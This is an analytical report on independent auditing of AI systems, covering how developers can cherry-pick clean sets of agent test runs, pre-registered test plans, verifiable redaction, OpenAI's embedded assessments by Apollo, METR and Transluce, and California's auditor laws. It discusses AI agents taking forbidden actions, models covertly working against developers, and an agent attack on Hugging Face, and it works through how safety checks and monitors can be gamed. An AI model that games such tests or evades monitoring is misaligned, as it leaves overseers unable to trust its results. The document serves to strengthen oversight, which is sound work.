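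Song, an independent researcher, has tried to prove which model produced a reply on the software that companies actually run, by checking a random sample of the calculation and allowing for rounding. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With the default settings, a provider could also replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This may be enough to catch a company that uses a cheaper model to save money. A safety auditor needs a stricter check, because a command that deletes a customer's files may be only a few tokens long. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof and would still not reliably catch one such command.

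### Twenty sets of runs

Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a result is genuine, but they don't show how many other results there were. Suppose the coding agent takes a forbidden action in exactly 1 of every 1,000 runs, so the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 is false. A set of 3,000 runs will still be clean about 5% of the time. If *q* is the chance that one set is clean, the chance that at least one of *m* sets is clean is

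1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

With *q* at 0.0497 and *m* at 20, the chance of at least one clean set is about 64%, so a developer who can run 20 sets and publish the best one will usually have a clean set to show.

| Sets of 3,000 runs | Chance of a clean set if the agent fails 1 run in 1,000 | If it fails 1 run in 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 14% |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 63% |

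Even 400 sets are only 1.2 million runs, which take little more than a day for an agent that does a million runs a day. The company might also report only the clean set without lying, if twenty teams each tested the agent once and the company sincerely considered the clean set the best-run test.

An auditor can prevent this by registering a plan before the first run. For the coding agent, the plan would contain the claim, the agent's identity hash, a hash of the task list, the number of runs and the passing criterion. A timestamp shows when the auditor registered it. The test software then writes a numbered entry in the log before each run starts and another when it ends.

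If the log contains 60,000 starts and the report covers 3,000 runs, readers know that 57,000 are missing and can ask for them. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the full set would contain about 60 failures. An auditor who planned from the start to allow 20 attempts could require about 6,000 runs without a failure in each attempt, to keep the overall chance of wrongly passing the agent at about 5%.

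Logging the start of a run matters because someone who sees it going badly could stop it and claim that it crashed. The plan should count a run with no recorded ending as a failure unless the auditor can show otherwise. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave publishes one statement before it receives the model and another after the test, so an abandoned test would leave an opening statement with no closing one. But the opening statement does not identify the model or the plan. Adding a hash of the plan would take almost no extra work and would let readers identify the unfinished test.

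The developer could still register 20 plans and draw attention to only one. Readers can find the other 19 by searching the log, but a search by identity hash will miss some if the developer changed a word of the prompt each time. The log should therefore also list plans by product name.

No log covers runs on the developer's private computers. Rehearsals there don't bias the statistics if the auditor then runs a new, randomly drawn set of tasks, because the new runs don't depend on the old ones. But if the developer knew the tasks in advance, it could bias the statistics by rehearsing them and submitting the agent only after a clean set of runs. The plan therefore contains a hash of the task list, and the auditor keeps the list itself secret until the test.

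### What registration achieved in medicine

Medical research has the same problem when researchers measure many outcomes and report only the favourable ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols and name its primary outcome, the result used to judge whether the treatment worked.

Registering trial outcomes seems to have helped. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials on heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after registering outcomes had become normal. But other things changed as well. For example, ordinary care may have improved, which would make it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

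Many researchers still report a different primary outcome from the one they registered. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* includes in outcome switching dropping the registered outcome, promoting a secondary outcome to primary and changing when the outcome is measured. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* covered 27 studies and found that the median share of trials with a mismatch was 31%, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 17% to 45%. More recently, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major mismatches in 27% of 285 registered trials in digestive and liver medicine.

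Changes to a trial's primary outcome appear to favour the treatment on the whole, though some have innocent reasons. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* found a mismatch in 33% of trials, and the trials that had changed their primary outcome reported larger effects, even after the researchers adjusted for other likely sources of bias.

Late registration is another weakness. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* examined 101 trials and found that researchers had registered 49 retrospectively. They had switched the primary outcome in 23 trials, and none of the 23 articles mentioned the change. The public register made it possible to discover the switches, but editors and reviewers evidently did not use it to stop them.

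AI auditors could enforce registration more strictly than medical journals do. A trial register describes the planned outcome in words, so someone has to compare it with the published article. For the coding agent, the auditor can write the criterion into the test program and include the program's hash in the registered plan. An enclave can then block any other program from running, and a reader's software can compare the hashes automatically. The log also shows whether the auditor registered the plan before starting the first run.

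### Whether the test measures safety

A genuine and complete result can still come from a bad test. Bicakci makes this point about grant scoring: hardware attestation can show that the agency applied its approved scoring rules to every application, but not that the rules are good. If the coding agent's test program has a bug that counts a crash as a clean run, the program's hash will still match the plan and the chip will sign the wrong score.

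The chip's signature also doesn't show whether the tasks resemble real use. Someone has to read the tasks and compare them with what customers ask for. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the tasks stay secret, so only the auditor and the regulator could make that comparison.

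## Public review: what outsiders can read and check

Most people who rely on an audit never see its secret tasks or logs, so they can find only the mistakes that are visible in what the auditor publishes.

### Five steps of reviewability

Suppose an auditor finds that the coding agent took no forbidden action in 3,000 runs. Outsiders might know only that an audit took place. With more access, they could read its conclusion, then its scope and methods, then its evidence, and even repeat the test. Each level of access lets them find errors they could not have found at the previous one.

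| What outsiders can do | What they need | An error they could catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know that the audit took place | A public notice naming the auditor and the system | The developer buries a bad audit, or cites one that never happened |
| Read the conclusion | The auditor's verdict in the auditor's own words | The developer advertises "no unsafe actions" when the verdict covers only the listed ones |
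| Read the scope and methods | The version, dates, source of the tasks and passing criterion | Customers no longer use the version that the auditor tested |
| Read the evidence | The transcripts and the auditor's reasoning | The auditor overlooked the use of someone else's password in run 2,118 |
| Repeat the test | The tasks, the test program and the same version of the agent | The transcripts are false, or the clean result was luck |

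The steps don't always come in this order. Anyone with a customer account can test a released agent without seeing the auditor's evidence. Even a reader with all 3,000 transcripts can't repeat the test if the developer has retired the version that was tested.

Few people will read 3,000 transcripts, but one competent critic who finds a problem in one of them can tell everyone else. An auditor who draws new tasks for each audit can publish the old ones afterwards with little harm to later audits.

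### How other fields publish

Financial auditors publish very little about their own work. They issue an opinion, usually a few pages long, mainly to state whether a company's accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" its finances. They keep the audit file confidential. Since 2019, auditors of the largest companies listed in the United States have also had to describe the hardest judgments they made. These descriptions may not help investors much. In 2018, Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues studied a similar British reform and found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports.

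A short audit opinion is useful in accounting because the company publishes its accounts and anyone can look up the accounting rules and auditing standards. Someone reading a two-page opinion on an AI developer's risk report would have a redacted report and no settled rules to compare it with, so they would need to see much more of the auditor's work.

The PCAOB publishes only part of each report on the audit firms it inspects. The public part describes faulty audits, generally without naming the clients. The other part covers defects in the firm's quality controls. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB must keep those criticisms secret permanently if the firm fixes the defects to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

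This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but investors may rely on a firm for years without learning of its defects. In October 2011 the PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report dated May 2008, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms. An AI auditor could set a similar deadline without keeping defects secret permanently. A developer needs time to fix a gap in its monitoring, but readers should learn about the gap once it is fixed, because earlier claims may have depended on that monitoring.

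The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lets outsiders read most of the evidence from its air-accident investigations. It puts factual reports, interview transcripts, photographs and test results in a public docket. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the NTSB opened a docket of nearly 4,000 pages that August.

Boeing took part in that investigation, as manufacturers normally do, but it did not control what information was released. After Boeing gave reporters non-public details in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigation's information. Companies can submit their own conclusions, which also go into the docket. People with a direct interest can ask the NTSB to reconsider its findings if they have new evidence or can show an error. In 2013 a group that included former investigators did this for TWA Flight 800, which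 had exploded off New York in 1996. The NTSB rejected the petition the next year and published its reasons.

The NTSB withholds some information. Federal law bars it from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although it can publish transcripts. The NTSB, a public body, decides whether to disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the owner's objections.

The EU's Digital Services Act is probably a closer model for AI, because it requires regular audits of technology companies. Article 37 makes online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and an auditor who can't reach an opinion on some point has to explain why. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with a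 report on its response to the auditor's recommendations. Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024.

A platform may remove confidential information from the public version, and anything that would endanger security or harm users. It must send regulators the complete version and explain the removals. Regulators, unlike ordinary readers, can therefore catch a platform that claims confidentiality to hide an embarrassing finding.

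The audits are weakest in their criteria, because many of the Act's obligations are vague and each platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. A reader who sees a "positive" result still has to look up the benchmark, and may find that the platform chose an easy one.

### New York City's missing audits

The European Commission publishes a list of the platforms that Article 37 covers, so anyone can notice a missing report. New York City has no such list for Local Law 144, its law on hiring algorithms, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

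The summary's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the disclosures the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, not used a tool, or decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and it largely leaves employers to judge whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

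Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that its tool was out of scope and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the fairness of hiring tools in general.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. So few complaints are poor evidence that employers were complying, because three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's reviewers examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, so the department's examination probably wasn't thorough.

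Voluntary AI audits have a similar problem. Readers know which six developers promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, but no deadline applies to the audits themselves. If one of the six has published nothing by the summer of 2027, the audit might be slow or unfavourable, or it might never have started. A public notice at the start of each audit, with an expected finishing date, would remove most of this uncertainty.

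### Who controls the text

Contracts between AI companies and evaluators mostly determine what the public may read. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared for their trade secrets and still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened.

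Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

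Under both answers, the company could still keep important findings from the public. Anthropic can refuse to approve a report by an evaluator on a first contract, who is least able to risk a dispute with the company. OpenAI doesn't need approval over a whole report if it can redact the sentence that matters. A contract Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing any confidential information without the company's consent, so what the evaluator can publish depends heavily on what the company counts as confidential.

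OpenAI's terms seem to have improved. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". In June 2026, METR (2026) published its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A legal team might reasonably check for secrets, but a communications team usually works to protect the company's reputation.

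That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything had been removed. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

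Evaluators and companies have also tried separating the private and public reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each of the four companies. Each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report and controlled its argument. This works well unless the argument needs a fact that a company withholds.

### The November 2026 assessments

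OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced the four outside groups that would work inside the company. Their tasks differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | Length | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Check four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months, with six staff | Two reports |
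| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a second assessment, of monitoring | None given | Its findings |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | A report that leaves out internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and debug training | None given | Some findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

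Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI conceded in a footnote, which thezvi quotes, that this arrangement is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

Apollo will check OpenAI's claims that training did not give models an incentive for subversion and that strong tests do not elicit it, as well as OpenAI's claims about internal use and detectable reasoning. Apollo's first public report will cover the training claim, and its second will cover the other three. Each report will list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

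OpenAI can have confidential information redacted from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot have a finding redacted simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Transluce has similar terms. It keeps editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report early and can request redactions. Transluce may state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

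The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than any redaction. The unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed the same tendencies in another such model, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would read about it, but the public would not.

Apollo can publish a statement by OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for a weekend, Apollo might be able to establish this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but presumably not what the engineer had said.

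There is a decent argument for this rule, since an engineer can misremember and an auditor shouldn't publish a rumour. But to get the confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must go on record, so OpenAI could often work out who had talked. Because OpenAI fired three safety researchers a few weeks earlier over their handling of sensitive information, some engineers will probably not mention the weekend at all.

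Refusals of access are handled better. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then the board committee, or directly to the committee. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, as with redactions, OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

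### Objections and the case for the pilots

The main complaint is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back" and argued that auditors hired for a specific job can't serve the purpose of embedded auditing.

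Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had already promised far more. Balesni asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, and nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi's summary, all three argued that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Their dispute with the company is a reason for some caution, but the published terms support much of what they say.

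Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This seems a serious omission, since claims about a company's practices are often the hardest for outsiders to test any other way.

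In early December, Apollo and OpenAI argued publicly about the terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

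Nightingale's researchers sided with Apollo and expect that it will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Infobae notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Without an example, outsiders can't tell whether Apollo faces a real obstacle or a slow start. A public list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce plans, would help a lot.

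In its defence, OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. In the announcement, quoted by ITPro, it argued that access to source code, training data and researchers lets assessors find failures the company "may not have anticipated". thezvi thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

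The pilots are a clear improvement on the summer, when evaluators could not disclose that a passage was missing. Apollo's right to publish "we could not tell, because OpenAI withheld this" is also valuable. Such a report would stop OpenAI from presenting its claims about subversion as independently confirmed, though it would not refute them.

### Trade secrets, security and misuse

The reasons companies give for redaction justify different treatment. Some of an auditor's evidence, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, could help people do serious harm, and the auditor should keep it secret indefinitely. Readers lose little, because they can still learn that the model produced a recipe, how often it did so and who confirmed that the recipe would work.

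Details of security flaws usually need to be withheld only for a limited time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is already customary in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, generally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix and publishes the details if the maker misses the deadline. Without a fixed date, a company could keep a finding private for as long as the flaw remained unfixed.

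Trade secrets are the hardest case for public review. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and an evaluator who leaked this would soon lose access everywhere. But the training details often determine how risky the models are. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November report was commercially sensitive for the same reason the public wanted it. An auditor can sometimes publish a range instead of an exact number, or publish the number a year later, when rivals have less use for it.

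Embarrassment isn't a good reason for redaction, but a company can cite a legitimate reason to remove evidence that embarrasses it. Suppose a report contains 20 pieces of evidence favourable to the company and 20 unfavourable, each with some confidential detail. The company asks the auditor to remove 5 of the favourable pieces and 15 of the unfavourable ones. It could defend each request individually, yet readers would see 15 favourable pieces and only 5 unfavourable ones. The auditor can reveal this pattern without disclosing anything confidential by publishing how many favourable and unfavourable pieces were removed.

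Someone other than the company should decide disputes over what to withhold. An opinion piece in Financial Express proposes giving that decision to an independent reviewer with security expertise when disclosure could enable harm. The company could still correct errors and add evidence, but the public report would record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement. The NTSB handles trade secrets similarly, but it has legal authority to do so.

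### A redacted report that readers can check

Readers of a redacted report also have to trust that nobody reworded the unredacted text. Hashing each paragraph separately with its own random string, called a salt, can remove the need for that trust. The salts keep readers from guessing the hidden text from its hash. SD-JWT, a specification for digital credentials, uses salted hashes so that people can prove their age without revealing their address. The scheme below illustrates how an AI auditor might use them.

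Say the report on the coding agent has five paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Content | In the public version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The claim, version and dates | Text |
| 2 | How the auditor chose and ran the tasks | Text |
| 3 | How the monitor recognises forbidden actions | Hash only, for security |
| 4 | The finding: two forbidden actions in 3,000 runs | Text |
| 5 | Transcripts of the two runs | Hash only, for trade secrets |

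Before the developer sees the draft, the auditor picks a separate salt *r*ᵢ for each paragraph *p*ᵢ and computes

*c*ᵢ = H(*i* ∥ *r*ᵢ ∥ *p*ᵢ)

where *i* is the paragraph's number. The auditor then joins the five results and hashes them to get a single commitment, *R* = H(*c*₁ ∥ *c*₂ ∥ *c*₃ ∥ *c*₄ ∥ *c*₅). The rest goes as follows:

1. The auditor publishes *R* and the number of paragraphs, with an outside timestamp, and only then sends the draft to the developer.
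2. The developer requests redactions and gives a reason for each.
3. The auditor publishes paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 with their salts. In place of paragraphs 3 and 5, readers see *c*₃ and *c*₅ and the reasons.
4. Any reader can hash the three visible paragraphs with their salts, add the two published hashes and check that the result is *R*.
5. A regulator receives the full report with all five salts and repeats the calculation. It confirms that the full and public versions match, then reads paragraphs 3 and 5 to judge whether the reasons hold up.

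It matters most that the auditor commits to its draft before the developer comments. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, and readers can't see the earlier draft. Under this scheme, if the developer persuaded the auditor to change "two forbidden actions" to "two minor irregularities", paragraph 4 would no longer match *R*. The auditor would have to publish the new wording as a correction with its own commitment, and the regulator could compare the two versions. A developer that had caught a real mistake would lose nothing, because the public would have seen only the first draft's hash.

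Paragraphs are a fairly crude unit, because to hide a single secret number the auditor has to hide the whole paragraph or split it in advance. When the auditor paraphrases a hidden quotation, as METR and Redwood did, the paraphrase won't match the hash, so the regulator has to judge whether it is fair.

The scheme also can't show what the auditor left out of the first draft. An auditor worried about not being invited back can soften that draft before computing the first hash, and every later check will still pass.

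A computer can check the hashes in less than a second, but judging the reasons requires expertise and a legal right to see the full text. The Digital Services Act already gives regulators that right for platform audits. In Transluce's pilot, only the OpenAI Foundation's board committee receives the complete findings. Until a regulator has the right to see such reports, OpenAI could agree to send the full version to an outside body as well, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already handles unreleased models.

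## Who checks the auditors

A regulator who can read the full audit report can catch dishonest redactions in the public version, but will find it harder to tell whether the auditor did the work properly. A finding of no forbidden actions in 3,000 runs looks the same whether the auditor studied every log or skimmed a few.

Reputation alone does little to keep auditors careful, because readers usually discover that an audit was poor only after something goes wrong. A coding agent with weak safeguards might do no serious damage for years, and its auditor would meanwhile gain satisfied clients and a good reputation. Even after an accident, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the auditor was careless, unlucky or deceived.

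### Inspecting audit firms

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) responsible for reviewing auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its money comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding payment.

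The inspectors pick some of a firm's recent audits, most because they look risky and a few at random, then read parts of the files and question the people who did the work. In the most serious kind of deficiency, the auditor issued an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still be correct. The share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 34% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

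These rates probably overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors focus on audits where they expect problems. The rates are still high for a profession with detailed standards, long experience and criminal penalties. Nobody routinely inspects the files of AI evaluators, so there is no comparable figure for them.

It is hard to test whether inspection improves audits, because every American firm that audits listed companies is subject to it. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux instead compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect some of these auditors, but some countries, including China, had refused to let it inspect local firms. The auditors the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported weak internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

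Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used the gradual introduction of inspections instead. In 2020 they reported that investors reacted more strongly to a company's profit figures once the inspection regime covered its auditor, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, and investors can be wrong, but together the two studies are decent evidence that inspection helps.

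Auditors who learn in advance which files will be inspected can improve them first, as KPMG did with a stolen list of the PCAOB's planned inspections. An inspector of AI auditors should therefore keep secret which files it will inspect until those files are closed. It would also need a legal right to see developers' confidential material, because the most important files contain it.

The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate left that provision out. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new board members. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is about 9% smaller than its 2025 budget.

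### A certifier in court

Courts can also punish bad auditors, but this can take a very long time. From 2001 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. European law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German inspection body TÜV Rheinland to do this.

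TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. By the time French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, so many of its victims sued TÜV.

In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt sought €40,000 in damages, and her case went to the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or read business records, and had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. Schmitt lost, but three years later Germany's highest civil court accepted in another PIP case that a certifier could in principle owe patients damages, and sent that case back to a lower court.

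A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent.

TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too. This is true, since PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. But they could do that only because they knew when the inspectors were coming. The EU has since required certifiers of such devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

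AI auditors could easily have the same defence. If a developer picks 80 transcripts and the auditor finds nothing wrong in them, the auditor can later argue that no rule required it to ask for more. A victim would have a much better case if the law or a recognised standard told auditors to test whether the evidence was complete.

### California's two laws

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires certain auditors to register, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher status for them.

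From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. One such law is SB 53 (2025), which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An audit of whether a developer had followed its framework would probably count, but METR's review of whether Anthropic's arguments about sabotage risk are sound might not.

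Registered auditors have to follow several independence rules:

- They may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a monitoring system they designed for the developer.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while it is under way.
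- They may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The third rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if that assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this ban. An auditor can now ask the developer for a job the day after signing a favourable report. This is a serious gap, because an auditor who hopes for a job can be lenient without telling anyone.

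Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards don't also have to follow these rules. This exemption seems sensible because the accountants' standards are stricter in several ways.

The auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, suitable remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the auditee followed its internal safety standards. It must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law. The rule on gaps would have required METR and Redwood to report the missing transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. They reported them without being required to, but the rule will matter more for less candid auditors.

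AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the report and supporting evidence for ten years, three years longer than accountants must keep theirs. Unlike AS 1215, it sets no deadline for closing the file and doesn't require auditors to log later changes. An auditor could edit the file throughout the ten years and still comply. The agency can adopt regulations, and a deadline for closing the file would be a good first one.

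Under California's AB 1405, the auditor's report goes to the auditee, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state. This also weakens enforcement. The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, but the law sets up no routine inspections, and people who can't read an audit are unlikely to know if it was careless. Enforcement of New York City's hiring law also relied on complaints, and there were hardly any. In California, the most useful complaints will probably come from auditors' own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

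### Voluntary verifiers and legal liability

SB 813 lets the same agency designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has skilled staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as misleading reports, poor documentation or conflicts of interest. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the law and its earlier versions.

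Each year an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance and funding that could affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers could learn from the report that an IVO had gained a major new donor, but not what it had found at any company.

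Neither law requires a company to have an audit. The main incentive in SB 813 is its effect on lawsuits, which the legislature weakened considerably. In an early version, a company could defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved body had certified its AI system. A later version replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. In the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. According to the law firm's summary on Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

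Removing the protection from lawsuits that certification would have given developers reduces their reasons to get an audit, but it probably also makes the audits they do get more honest. With that protection, the most valuable verifier would have been the one that certified most easily.

### What California may require next

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought several dates forward:

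| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029. The order also asked the agency to study stronger measures, including IVOs working on site at large frontier developers and independent verification of the safety documents that developers must file.

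Under the resulting recommendations, published in November, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state would also consider having officials assign the evaluations. Verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

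These measures would fix some of the biggest gaps in the September laws, but they have no legal force until the legislature passes them. Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but he did not mention audits in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Other states and Congress

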